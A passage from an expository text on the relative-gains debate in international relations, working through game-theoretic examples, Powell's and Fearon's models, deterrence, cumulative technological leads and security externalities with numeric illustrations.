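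In a pure coordination game, by contrast, weighing a rival's payoff does not change which outcomes a state prefers, as long as the weight r is below 1. If agreeing on either standard is worth 1 to each state and disagreeing is worth 0, subtracting r times the rival's payoff makes agreement worth 1 − r and leaves disagreement at 0. Two rivals that both drive on the right have no reason to switch sides just because the rule also helps the other.

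### When only the difference counts

If r is exactly 1, a state cares only about the gap between its own payoff and its rival's, so the two states' relative payoffs always add up to zero. Duersch and colleagues prove that this holds for every symmetric two-player game, and that every symmetric zero-sum game is the relative-payoff version of some other game.

In a two-by-two game at r = 1, R and P both become 0, so only the difference between T and S matters. If T is greater than S, both players defect. Duersch and colleagues point out that different games can have the same relative-payoff version. This happens with the stag hunt and chicken examples above, where T − S is 2 in both, although the stag hunt began as a problem of trust and chicken as a contest of nerve. In the example where cooperation was always best, players who care only about the gap end up with the worst outcome in the table,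 getting 0 each instead of 4.

This extreme is mainly useful as a limiting case. At r = 0.99, two states would still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and they would sign a treaty with equal gains if they could be sure that both would keep it. At r = 1, they would be indifferent to such a treaty. The claim that two rivals are in a zero-sum contest is therefore much stronger than the claim that each cares a great deal about the other's gains.

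The weight also matters when states choose an amount instead of one of two moves. Duersch and colleagues include a simple arms race in which a country's payoff depends on its lead in weapons minus the cost of its own weapons. For example, suppose each unit of lead adds 4 to the payoff, each unit of deficit subtracts 4, and x units of weapons cost x²/2. Each country buys 4 units when the weight r is zero. A positive weight raises this to 4(1 + r), because each country then values the rival's loss from another unit as well as its own gain.

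| r | Units each country buys | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 18 |
| 1 | 8 | 32 |

Neither country gets a lead in any row. When r rises from 0 to 1, the weapons double and their cost quadruples. The example may exaggerate the effect, since the value of a lead already includes some of the reasons a state would mind its rival's strength. An analyst who includes security in the payoffs and then adds r may count the same danger twice.

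### How much more the future has to matter

A prisoner's dilemma stays a prisoner's dilemma at every r below 1, so in a single round the result is the same: both defect. The effect appears when the states play repeatedly. Let T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and suppose that each state again punishes a defection for ever. Substituting the new payoffs into the earlier condition, δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), gives

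δ ≥ (2 + 3r) / (4 + r).

Concern for relative gains raises this requirement. Cheating becomes more tempting because the state that cheats also values its partner's loss. The later punishment hurts less because it falls on both sides, and the rival's loss partly offsets the state's own. The last column of the table shows the average number of rounds if δ is the chance of another round.

| r | Gain from cheating once | Loss in each later round | Discount factor needed | Average number of rounds |
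|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 4.25 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | no finite number |

The requirement rises slowly at first as r increases. Two governments that expect to deal with each other for decades could cooperate at an r of one half or even three quarters, if each could see what the other was doing. Governments that might lose office next year, or that expect a war, could cooperate only at a much lower r. Meeting the requirement does not guarantee cooperation, as the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled show.

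In *Nice Strategies in a World of Relative Gains*, Busch and Reinhardt (1993) added a concern for relative gains to the prisoner's dilemma and ran a computer tournament modelled on Axelrod's, varying both his payoffs and his mix of strategies. Cooperation could emerge even when the concern was strong, as long as enough of the strategies retaliated against defection. They concluded that realists had overstated their case, since a greater concern for relative gains does not necessarily make cooperation less likely.

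A small calculation suggests why retaliation matters so much. Suppose some programs in a population always cooperate and the rest play tit for tat. A newcomer plays 20 rounds with each of them, with the payoffs above. If r is zero, the newcomer does better by always defecting than by playing tit for tat when more than 47 percent of the population always cooperates. If r is one half, the threshold falls to 18 percent. A newcomer that always defects can exploit an unconditional cooperator in every round, but a tit-for-tat player only once. As r rises, it takes a smaller share of unconditional cooperators to make always defecting the better strategy.

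Busch and Reinhardt were right that concern for relative gains doesn't rule out cooperation, since for every r below 1, some discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain it. But their "not necessarily" leaves open the possibility that the concern prevents cooperation in some cases. Cooperation depends on the threat of retaliation, and a government may be slow to retaliate if its own exporters would suffer. The result of a tournament also depends on which strategies enter. The strategies from Axelrod's second tournament survive, but the final program that ran them does not. Gaffney and Glynatsi (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the old Fortran code to work with modern compilers. Researchers could now use the restored strategies to rerun the tournament with different values of r.

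### If states fear only falling behind

The formula V − rW fits Grieco's defensive positionalists badly because it rewards a state for being ahead. To check which results depend on that reward, we can assume that a state minds only its partner's lead. R, P and T then stay the same, because the state is not behind in any of those outcomes. Only the sucker's payoff changes, from S to S − k(T − S).

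The table compares this with Grieco's own formula, in which a k of 1 corresponds to an r of one half.

| Result | Grieco's formula | Fear of falling behind only |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (4, 3, 2, 1) becomes a prisoner's dilemma | k above 1/2 | never |
| Chicken (4, 3, 2, 1) becomes a prisoner's dilemma | k above 1/2 | k above 1/2 |
| A state refuses its partner's standard (2, 1, 0) | k above 1 | k above 1 |
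| A refuses a deal worth 2 to it and 5 to B | k above 2/3 | k above 2/3 |
| Discount factor needed when k is 1 (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) | 0.78 | 0.50 |

A state that only fears falling behind has the same thresholds for refusing an unequal deal, because the state that refuses is the one that would fall behind. But a stag hunt remains a stag hunt, because a lead is worth nothing to such a state and it has no reason to abandon a partner that cooperates. When k is 1, it needs to be 75 percent confident that its partner will cooperate, compared with 50 percent when k is zero. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the discount factor needed for cooperation doesn't change, though a state suffers more when its partner cheats.

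The choice of formula therefore affects which claims about relative gains hold. The claims that relative gains turn trust problems into prisoner's dilemmas, or shorten the shadow of the future, depend on the assumption that states value being ahead, which is closer to Mearsheimer's picture of states than to Grieco's. The claim that states turn down lopsided bargains requires only Grieco's weaker assumption.

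### Snidal's result for two states

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but how much depends on the game they start with. If absolute gains alone would put them in a prisoner's dilemma, this concern makes the dilemma worse. Otherwise, seeking relative gains is "much less consequential".

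The stag hunt is consistent with Snidal's finding, even though an r of just over 1/3 turns it into a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, every increase in r raises the discount factor needed for cooperation. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium for any r up to 1/3, even if the states will never meet again. Above 1/3, the resulting prisoner's dilemma is fairly mild. The next table gives the discount factor needed in three games that differ only in how they assign the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1 to outcomes.

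| r | Began as a prisoner's dilemma | Began as chicken | Began as a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

If r, the weight each state puts on the gap in payoffs, is one half, two states that began with a stag hunt can cooperate if they value the next round at least a third as much as this one. Two that began with a prisoner's dilemma must value it at least four fifths as much. This difference nearly disappears as r approaches 1, because concern for the gap then outweighs the payoffs of the original game.

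The margin depends on the size of the payoffs. If catching the stag were worth 10 instead of 4 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the threshold would be 7/9, or about 0.78, and few states would reach it. If it were worth 3.1, the threshold would be just under 0.05, and a slight concern for relative gains would be enough to turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Both games are stag hunts, so an analyst cannot judge how safe cooperation is from the label alone. Increasing the value of joint success, which Oye recommended as a way out of the prisoner's dilemma, also protects a stag hunt from becoming one.

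Snidal also concluded, in the realists' favour, that the concern for relative gains gives scholars a good reason to treat anarchy between two states as a prisoner's dilemma, even if the absolute payoffs alone would make cooperation easier. When r is high enough, many other games become prisoner's dilemmas too. The early theorists of cooperation treated such dilemmas as typical of world politics, and between two bitter rivals they may have been right because of relative gains, which most of them left out.

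Snidal's finding is most convincing where the two sides would gain about equally. In the battle of the sexes, which is not a prisoner's dilemma, an r of just over 0.5 still prevents agreement on either standard. A deal that gave A 1 and B 10 would fail at an r of just over 0.1, even if neither side could cheat.

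## When can a rival turn its gains into force or coercion?

A weight such as r measures how much a state minds its partner's gain, but doesn't explain why. Powell left the weight out in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*. The states in his game care only about their own welfare, but may still refuse a profitable deal because a partner that gains more today may use the difference to take something from them tomorrow. Whether it would depends largely on the cost of fighting.

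### Powell's game

Two states deal with each other over two periods. In the first, they choose their trade policies. Each would like to protect its own market while the other keeps its market open, but both do better under free trade than under mutual protection. In the second period, they can trade again or, if force is available, attack. What each state earned in the first period affects how well it would do in a war. A state's payoff is what it gets over the two periods minus its losses from any fighting, and doesn't include its partner's income.

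With only two periods, cooperation should break down, starting from the last period, as it does in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. Powell avoided this by adding a third trade policy, closing the border. If both borders are closed, neither state gains by opening its own, so mutual closure is an equilibrium, and a worse one than mutual protection. A state can therefore credibly threaten to close its border in the second period if its partner cheats in the first.

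If both states would lose so much by fighting that neither would attack, this threat can sustain free trade even when one state gains more from it than the other. The state that gains less has no reason to mind. If they would lose little by fighting, the state with the larger gain could benefit from attacking in the second period. The other foresees this and won't accept the smaller share, so the same unequal cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Institutionalists would expect the first result and neorealists the second, but the states want the same things in both cases.

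### A worked example

The figures from here on are new illustrations, not published results, except where an author is named. Suppose A holds a province worth 50 to each side, and B wants it. In the first period, the two can sign a deal worth 2 to A and 4 to B. In the second, B can attack. Without the deal, B would have a 0.3 chance of winning a war. With it, B could spend its lead of 2 on weapons, which would raise that chance to 0.4.

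If B will attack with or without the deal, the deal raises A's expected loss by 0.1 × 50 = 5. A gains only 2 from the deal, so its net value to A is 2 − 5 = −3, and A refuses. A would accept an equal split of 3 each, because it would leave the odds unchanged.

But B will attack only if its expected winnings exceed its cost of fighting. Those winnings are 0.3 × 50 = 15 without the deal and 0.4 × 50 = 20 with it. In the table, war costs both sides the same amount.

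| Cost of war to each side | Does B attack without the deal? | Does B attack after the deal? | Effect of the deal on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | yes | yes | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| 18 | no | yes | 2 − 20 − 18 = −36 |
| 25 | no | no | +2 |
| more than 50 | no | no | +2 |

When war costs more than 50, attacking would leave B worse off even if it were certain to win, so A can sign the deal without estimating B's chance of winning. A cost of 25 is enough to make this deal safe, but A has to trust its estimate of that chance, and several such deals in a row could raise it above 0.5, where B would gain by attacking.

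The deal harms A most when war costs 18, not when war costs least. When war costs 10, B attacks whatever A does, so the deal only worsens A's odds. When war costs 18, B attacks only if A signs, so by signing A would exchange a gain of 2 for an expected loss of 38. A therefore refuses, and there is no war. A historian would find no attack and perhaps no threat, and might wrongly conclude that force had no bearing on A's refusal.

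B also loses from A's refusal. If B could bind itself not to attack, A would sign and B would get 4. But A knows that once the deal is in place, an attack would be worth 20 − 18 = 2 to B, so B's promise isn't credible. This is a commitment problem, in which a party can't credibly promise not to exploit a later advantage. It differs from cheating on the deal, since B could cut every tariff on schedule and still attack.

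Valuing the future also makes cooperation harder here, because the profit comes first and the danger later, whereas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma it can make cooperation easier. If war costs 10 and A's discount factor is δ, A refuses the deal when 5δ is more than 2, or δ is above 0.4. A government that expected to lose office within the year might therefore sign a deal that a government planning for the next generation would refuse.

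### Concern as a result of circumstances

In the example with a war cost of 10, each unit of B's lead adds 0.05 to B's chance of winning, so A loses 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. If V is A's gain and W is B's, the deal is worth V − 2.5(W − V) to A. This is Grieco's formula with k = 2.5, even though A does not care about B's income in itself. It is an example of what Powell meant by a reduced form.

Grieco's formula counts a state's lead as a benefit, and the example also makes this more plausible for a state that only fears falling behind. A lead for A would reduce B's chance of winning, so it would be useful to A even if A had no wish to dominate anyone.

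The next table shows how k changes with A's situation. In the first three rows, the losses from war are small enough that B would attack with or without a deal.

| Situation | Stake | Rise in B's chance of winning per unit of lead | Implied k | Most B can gain for each 1 A gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| B can't easily turn income into arms | 50 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 5 |
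| B wants something less valuable | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 3 |
| War costs too much for B ever to attack | 50 | any | 0 | no limit |

The same government can therefore be relaxed about one partner's gains and alarmed by another's, and its attitude to either can change within a few years. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger 1996), a review of research on international regimes, reports that Grieco expected this concern to weaken when two states share an enemy, when one is so much stronger that no likely gap could change their positions, and when the gains are hard to turn into military strength or bargaining power. All three conditions fit the calculation. A common enemy gives B a better use for its weapons than attacking A, and when the balance is very unequal, another unit of income barely affects who would win.

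Such a concern is instrumental because A minds B's lead only for what B could do with it. A state with an intrinsic concern would dislike the lead itself, perhaps out of pride or because its government wants to be first. A series of decisions can help distinguish the two concerns. A state with an instrumental concern should worry more about its rival's gains in machine tools than about equal gains in tourism, whereas a state with an intrinsic concern would mind the gains in tourism as well.

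According to Miller's summary, Powell argued in *Anarchy in international relations theory* that scholars had mistaken concern about relative gains for a cause when it was an effect. So even if governments that worry about relative gains cooperate less, the worry may not be the reason, because a danger of war could cause both.

*'Less Filling, Tastes Great'*, an essay on the same debate, goes further and treats states' goals as by-products of other things, so that specifying a theory only redescribes a strategic environment. This seems too strong, because the states in Powell's game do have a goal, their own welfare, and without it the cost of fighting would not explain their behavior.

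### Coercion without war

B may be able to profit from its lead without fighting. Suppose again that war costs each side 10. After the deal, A would expect to lose 20 in territory and 10 in costs if B attacked, so it would give up land worth up to 30 to avoid a war. Without the deal, it would give up no more than 25. B's threat is credible in both cases, because an attack would be worth 10 to B after the deal and 5 without it. B would accept no less than those amounts in return for not attacking. The deal therefore raises both the least B would accept and the most A would concede by 5. However well B bargains, it can extract 5 more than it could without the deal, which leaves A 3 worse off overall even if there is no war.

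*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) models bargaining of this kind. Two states take turns proposing how to divide a territory, and each can accept the other's offer, make a counteroffer or attack. If the whole territory is worth 1, a state's payoff from war is its chance of winning minus its cost of fighting. The probability of war depends on the mismatch between the balance of power and the existing division of the territory. If each state already holds about as much as it could expect to win, attacking would leave it worse off, so the probability of war is zero, even if one side is much stronger. As the mismatch grows, war generally becomes more likely.

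Powell kept the balance of power fixed in that model and left shifts in power for later work. But the payoffs suggest that a deal that strengthens B can make war either more or less likely. Suppose the whole territory is worth 1, each state holds half, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.08. If each has an even chance of winning, neither wants to attack. An unequal deal that raised B's chance to 0.6 would make war worth 0.52 to B, slightly more than the 0.5 it holds.

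Suppose that B holds 60 percent of the territory but has only a 45 percent chance of winning a war. A is the dissatisfied state, because it holds 0.4 and could expect 0.55 − 0.08 = 0.47 from fighting. If a deal raised B's chance to 55 percent, A could expect only 0.45 − 0.08 = 0.37, and neither side would want a war. The deal would make peace safer, but A might still refuse it, because A would lose its power to demand a larger share. A state can therefore worry about relative gains because it hopes to coerce its partner, as well as because it fears attack.

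In Powell's model, states that know each other's payoffs always reach a settlement, so war requires uncertainty about the other side's willingness to fight. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* explains that this uncertainty is hard to remove because leaders have an incentive to exaggerate their resolve to get better offers. If a government knew its adversary's resolve, it could demand as much as possible without causing a war.

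Such uncertainty can also prevent the original deal. If A doesn't know whether B would lose 10 or 25 by going to war, it doesn't know whether it would itself lose 5 or nothing by signing. Since A gains 2 from the deal, it refuses if it thinks B's smaller loss is more than 40 percent likely. B would like to appear reluctant to fight while it is seeking a trade deal, but eager to fight when it later makes demands. If a government has spent years building a reputation for toughness, others may refuse deals that would make it richer.

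### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which using force would badly hurt the state that uses it. If each of two states could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, a full-scale war would do both more harm than almost any territorial gain could justify. By Powell's reasoning, neither should then mind much if the other gains more from trade. Powell cites two books that discuss the wider effects of these weapons, Bernard Brodie's *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959) and Robert Jervis's *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989).

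But nuclear powers can fight each other without using their nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir the following year. A government is unlikely to start a nuclear war over mountain posts, so deterring an attack on them depends on the losses expected in a conventional war and the risk that it will escalate. A rival's extra income could still matter in a dispute of that size.

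A state can also exploit the risk of escalation. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling described crises in which neither side would choose a nuclear war, but each could raise the danger that events would get out of control. If each side would lose 1,000 in such a war, a deliberate attack over a stake of 50 makes no sense. But a crisis with a 1 percent chance of ending in that war carries an expected loss of only 10 for each side, so B might start one, hoping that A would give way.

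Income probably matters less in such a crisis than how much each side cares about the dispute and how much risk it will accept. B's trade profits would be more dangerous if they paid for something that weakened A's deterrent, such as missile defences or better ways of finding A's submarines. B might then be able to strike first and suffer only tolerable damage from A's retaliation. Two nuclear powers could therefore trade grain without asking who gains more and still refuse to share sonar technology. The hope or fear that advanced AI would make attack safer for the attacker raises the same problem.

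### The price of deterrence

The examples so far took the cost and odds of war as given, but states spend money to make attacks unprofitable. In James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, two states repeatedly decide how much to arm and whether to attack. They can use their arms to take territory, and the arms also influence how they settle other disputes. Both states would save money by limiting their forces, but if forces were very small, one state could suddenly build up and conquer the other before it had time to respond. Each state therefore keeps paying, even in peacetime, for enough weapons to discourage such an attempt.

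This spending gives A a reason to watch B's gains even if A never expects a war. Suppose B could quickly convert its lead of 2 into weapons, and A must keep enough defences to stop them. If defence costs half as much as attack, A has to spend another 1 and still gains 1 from the deal. If defence costs twice as much, A has to spend 4 and loses 2 overall.

A would refuse the deal in the second case even though deterrence works and B never attacks. The fact that war would be ruinous for both sides therefore does not show that A can ignore B's gain. War may be ruinous because A has spent money on deterrence, and B's gain may mean that A has to spend more. Nuclear weapons probably reduce this problem, since a country with a secure nuclear force does not have to match each new tank its rival builds, but it still has to pay for conventional forces and for protecting its missiles.

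### Bargaining power without force

According to Hasenclever and colleagues, Grieco argued in 1993 that Powell's model left out several sources of concern, including non-military bargaining power. A partner that has gained more may be able to demand better terms in the next negotiation, and then in others, until the weaker state has little freedom to make its own decisions.

Suppose two states, A and B, will never fight but must negotiate next year over how to divide a joint gain of 50. If B's earlier lead lets it hold out longer and so raises its share from 50 to 60 percent, A loses 5. This is the same loss as in the province example, and making war more expensive would not prevent it.

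In his reply, Powell discussed the value of making different assumptions about states' preferences and the constraints they face. The example fits his general approach well, because B's lead matters only for its later consequences. But readers might take a narrower claim from the 1991 model, that states can ignore relative gains once force is too costly to use, and Grieco's objection counts against that claim. States can ignore relative gains then only if the gap also has little effect on later bargaining.

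Yet the state that gains more from a deal doesn't always end up with more bargaining power. Hasenclever and colleagues note that a state with less need of cooperation can get its way by threatening to leave. If a deal is worth 2 a year to A and 4 to B, B loses more if it ends, so A may be able to demand better terms. B's larger gain strengthens B in later negotiations only if B can keep the benefit after the deal ends. B would keep a manufacturing technique its engineers had learned, but its export income would stop when the exports did, leaving only what it had saved or invested. A might therefore be wise to accept an unequal deal in ordinary goods and refuse one with the same payoffs that involved training B's engineers.

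Grieco's other concern, the loss of autonomy, is harder to classify. If A values its freedom to decide because dependence on B would eventually lead to a loss of money or territory, the concern is instrumental. But a government may also value independence for its own sake, as many former colonies have done, in which case no change in the cost of fighting or the terms of trade would fully remove its objection. Such a government may still not object to B's gain itself. It could accept a deal that made B much richer but gave B no power over A, and refuse a smaller, equal deal that put B in charge of A's electricity grid.

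## When does a small advantage grow into a larger one?

In the province example, B came out of the deal with a lead of 2 and still had that lead when it decided whether to attack. In practice, a lead can shrink or grow before anyone uses it. B's competitors may copy whatever made it richer, or B may use its profits to win the next contract. John Matthews, in *Current Gains and Future Outcomes* (1996), argued that relative gains matter most when they cumulate, so that winning one round makes it easier to win the next. Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, cite Matthews for the similar point that concern about relative gains in trade arises when a policy is likely to affect later dealings between the two countries.

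The sums below illustrate the idea and are not published results.

### A lead that stays and a lead that grows

Suppose A and B each have an income of 100. A one-off deal raises B's income to 105, and afterwards both grow by 2 percent a year. Ten years later A has 122 and B has 128, so B is still 5 percent ahead. Now suppose the deal adds nothing to B's income at first but raises its growth to 7 percent a year, while A's stays at 2 percent. After ten years B has 197 and is 61 percent ahead.

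| Years after the deal | B's lead from a one-off gain | B's lead from faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 27% |
| 10 | 5% | 61% |
| 20 | 5% | 160% |

After one year the two cases look the same. The figures may take several years to show which kind of lead a government faces, so the government has to judge from the nature of the industry instead.

Few trade deals could add 5 percentage points to a country's growth, but a single industry can easily grow that much faster than its foreign rival. If the advantage were only half a point a year, B would need ten years to build a 5 percent lead.

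Even in the first case, the absolute gap widens from 5 to about 6. In *Which Synthesis?*, Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi (2010) point out that states worried about power might try to preserve either the ratio between them or the absolute difference. They say it is an empirical question which change states find more threatening.

Gains are cumulative in Matthews's sense when a lead itself causes further gains. Faster growth does not always meet this definition. B might grow faster because its people save more or its workforce is younger, and it would then pull ahead with or without the deal.

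### What makes a lead grow

One cause is learning by doing. Suppose the cost of building an aircraft falls by 20 percent each time a manufacturer doubles the total number it has built. If B's manufacturer has built 2,000 and A's has built 1,000, B's costs are 20 percent lower. But if each then builds 1,000 a year, after four years the totals are 6,000 and 5,000, and B's cost advantage has shrunk to about 6 percent. To keep its 20 percent advantage, B must outsell A by two to one every year, and to widen it, B must outsell A by more than that. Learning therefore produces a growing lead only if lower costs win B a large enough share of new orders.

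Economies of scale can help B win those orders. If designing an airliner costs 10 billion dollars however many the manufacturer sells, the design adds 10 million to the price of each aircraft when it sells 1,000 and 20 million when it sells 500. The larger seller can charge less and sell still more. If A's manufacturer gives up, A has to pay for a new design and train a new workforce before it can compete again.

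Technical standards also favour the side that won last time. Customers own equipment that works with the winning standard, and the firms that developed it hold the patents and employ the experienced engineers. Those firms therefore start ahead when the industry writes the next version. The winner can also put its profits into research, and if that produces a better product, its next profits will be larger.

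From the start of the computer industry until the 1980s, American companies made most of the important innovations, set the main standards and held more than two thirds of the world market. We would expect this if these mechanisms were at work, but it doesn't prove that they were, because the companies also had a large home market and military customers.

### What wears a lead away

Knowledge spreads as engineers change jobs, scientists publish, and buyers take products apart to see how they work. Economists call this diffusion, and it is the main limit on a technological lead. Imitation usually costs less than invention because the imitator already knows that the thing can be done and which approach worked. Diminishing returns also slow the leader. Once B has made the easy improvements, it may have to spend twice as much on research for the same progress, while A can still make the easy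 ones.

Trade can speed up diffusion. If A buys B's machine tools, A's factories can use them and its engineers can study them. If A's government refuses the purchase because B would profit more, A may end up further behind than if it had accepted.

A lead grows if the forces that widen it are stronger than those that narrow it. If learning and reinvestment add 10 percent to B's lead each year but imitation removes 20 percent, the lead shrinks by 10 percent a year, from 5 to 1.7 after ten years. With the two rates reversed, it grows to 13 over the same period.

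This affects how much A should care about the gap today. Suppose each unit of B's lead reduces A's payoff by 0.1 a year, through extra defence spending or worse terms in later negotiations, and A's discount factor is 0.9. Adding up the discounted losses over all future years gives an implied value of k, Grieco's coefficient of sensitivity to gaps.

| Yearly change in B's lead | What is left of a lead of 1 after ten years | Implied k | Most B can gain for each 1 A gains |
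|---|---|---|---|
| falls by half | 0.001 | 0.18 | 6.5 |
| falls by 20% | 0.11 | 0.36 | 3.8 |
| no change | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| grows by 5% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.55 |
| grows by 10% | 2.6 | 10 | 1.1 |

B is equally dangerous in every row, and only the persistence of its lead varies. If the gains from the tariff deal came only once, A would sign as long as it expected the lead to fade by more than about 6 percent a year. If the lead grows by more than 11 percent a year, the sum has no finite value, and A would refuse any deal that left B even slightly ahead. No lead grows at that rate for ever, so the last rows probably overstate the concern. But they show why a government might object to a small gap in jet engines and ignore a much larger one in clothing exports, where a good year does little to lower the next year's costs and competitors can buy the same sewing machines.

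Territory, like a growing industry, can turn a small advantage into a larger one. In James Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), two states bargain over land in successive periods, and how they divide it in one period determines their odds in a war in the next. Suppose a mountain pass is worth only 1 as land, but holding it would raise by 0.1 B's chance of conquering the province worth 50. If B is going to attack, A's expected loss from giving up the pass is 1 + (0.1 × 50) = 6. A state can therefore have reason to resist small concessions even if it cares nothing for the land itself.

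### Trade with allies and with adversaries

B can become more dangerous even if its lead doesn't grow. Joanne Gowa argued that the ordinary gains from trade can have this effect. A country that trades can concentrate on what it makes most efficiently and import the rest. It then needs fewer workers and less capital to supply its population, and it can use some of the freed workers and capital to build up its armed forces.

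Gowa called the result a security externality. An externality is an effect on people outside a transaction, whose interests the buyer and seller therefore ignore. A company that sells machinery to B considers the price but not B's navy. If B is an adversary, its stronger navy makes everyone in A less safe, and private companies will trade with B more than A's government would like. If B is an ally, its stronger navy also helps defend A, and companies may trade with B too little. A's government therefore has a reason to keep tariffs on an adversary's goods and remove them from an ally's. Gowa and Edward Mansfield later looked for this pattern in trade data.

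Suppose A gains 2 from a deal, B gains 5, and B spends a tenth of its gain, 0.5, on arms. If B is an adversary and A has to match that spending, the deal is worth 1.5 to A. If B is an ally and each unit B spends saves A half a unit, the deal is worth 2.25 to A.

The externality comes from B's whole gain, not just from its lead. An adversary that gained only 2 would still buy some weapons, and A would still have to respond to them. In the formula V − rW, the weight r is the share of B's gain that goes into arms, multiplied by what A must spend to offset each unit. Here r is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

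If B is an ally, the weight is negative, here −0.05, so A does better the more B gains. A negative weight is easier to reconcile with Grieco's claim that k never reaches zero if we consider how long B's gain will last. A can safely welcome an ally's gain that will fade within a few years, but a technological lead might outlast the alliance.

### Offsetting the danger with one's own gain

In *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?*, James Morrow (1997) argued that the relative-gains argument overlooks how a state that fears its partner's weapons can use its gains from trade to buy weapons of its own. The state is still better off with trade than without it as long as it doesn't spend its entire gain on the military. It would have to spend the whole gain only if the division were very unequal or if states put a large fraction of their gains into arms. Morrow supported this with a formal model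 of whether trade agreements are enforceable, covering three types of goods, and concluded that concern with relative gains should not block trade even between rivals.

The defence example in the previous section looked worse for A because it assumed that B could turn its whole lead into weapons. Most governments spend only a few percent of national income on their armed forces. If B spent 4 percent of its 5 billion dollars a year, it would have another 200 million for arms, which A could match with a tenth of its own 2 billion. B's buildup would usually be slow too, because a navy needs years to turn a larger budget into ships and trained crews, and A could see it happening.

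The next table shows how unequal a deal can be before A would have to spend everything it gained.

| Share of B's gain spent on arms | Cost to A of offsetting each unit | Most B can gain for each 1 A gains |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 25 |
| 4% | 3 | 8.3 |
| 25% | 1 | 4 |
| 25% | 3 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

A would refuse the tariff deal, in which B gains 2.5 for each 1 that A gains, only in the last two rows. In the first row, A would accept a deal far more lopsided than almost any negotiator would propose.

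These figures leave out B's reaction. B may see A's new weapons as a threat and buy more of its own. For example, B might spend 0.5 on arms, with A matching all of B's spending. If B then buys another half a unit for each unit A buys, A ends up spending 1 instead of 0.5 and still keeps half of its gain of 2. But if B matched each unit in full, both would keep buying arms until one had spent its whole gain or decided to stop, and both might regret trading.

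*Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman 1996) gives two more reasons to expect little trouble. The countries that most threaten each other are likely to have low relative gains from trade, and a state that refuses to trade must consider whether the economic conflict will make the threat worse. The first reason is weaker if governments have already restricted the trade that would have produced large relative gains. The second still applies, because a rival that has lost its export markets has less to lose by fighting.

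Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi summarise Morrow's result as showing that relative gains and security externalities block peacetime trade between rivals only in "unusual circumstances". One such circumstance is when a rival is heavily militarised. A government preparing for war may put most of its new income into arms, as in the last row of the table, and its partner then cannot safely let it take more than half of the gains.

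Goods that improve weapons directly are another exception, because the calculation treats B's gain as income, only part of which goes to the armed forces. If A sells B the machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, the sale may bring B little income and still weaken A's defences badly. The cost of finding the quieter submarines has almost no relation to the price of the tools. Some military advantages are also hard to offset at any price, and more defence spending would not restore bargaining power that A had lost on a matter unrelated to force.

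A's government may also be unable to use the country's gain. The profits from trade go to exporters and the savings go to consumers, so the government has to tax these gains before it can spend them. If voters or industries resist the tax, A becomes richer but less secure.

Morrow's argument is weakest where gains accumulate. Suppose A gains 2 a year from a deal and at first spends 0.5 a year to offset B's advantage. If the advantage and the spending needed to offset it both grow by 15 percent a year, after ten years A is spending its whole gain on defence. If B has already learned the technique or captured the market by then, A would lose its 2 a year by leaving the deal and would still need the extra defence. The best time to refuse was at the start, when B's lead was small and A had the least evidence that it would grow.

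A lead that grows quickly also leaves less time to respond. If A needs five years to build up its defences, a lead that doubles every ten years gives it time to adjust, while one that doubles every year will be 32 times as large by the time the new defences are ready. Yearly doubling has lasted long in hardly any industry, though some people expect it in AI research once AI systems can speed up that research themselves.

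## Does the problem fade when there are more than two states?

If a third state, C, takes no part in the tariff deal, A still falls 3 billion dollars a year behind B by signing, but it also moves 2 billion ahead of C. Snidal based a reply to the realists on this point. In relative terms, the other partner's gain offsets some of each partner's own, but both gain on every state outside the deal. Concern for relative gains should therefore obstruct cooperation less as the number of states rises.

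### A simple version of the result

The derivation below is a simplification, not Snidal's own model, and the other sums in this section are also new illustrations unless they carry an author's name. Suppose there are n states, and A spreads its weight r evenly over the n − 1 others. If A gains a, B gains b and the outsiders gain nothing, the deal is worth

a − (r / (n − 1)) × b

to A. A accepts as long as B's gain is less than (n − 1) / r times its own. The table shows what this means for a state with an r of 1, which cares only about its position. The last column uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

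| Number of states | Most B can gain for each 1 A gains | Value of the tariff deal to A (billions) | Discount factor needed to keep cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.44 | 0.57 |

With an r of one half, the limits in the second column double.

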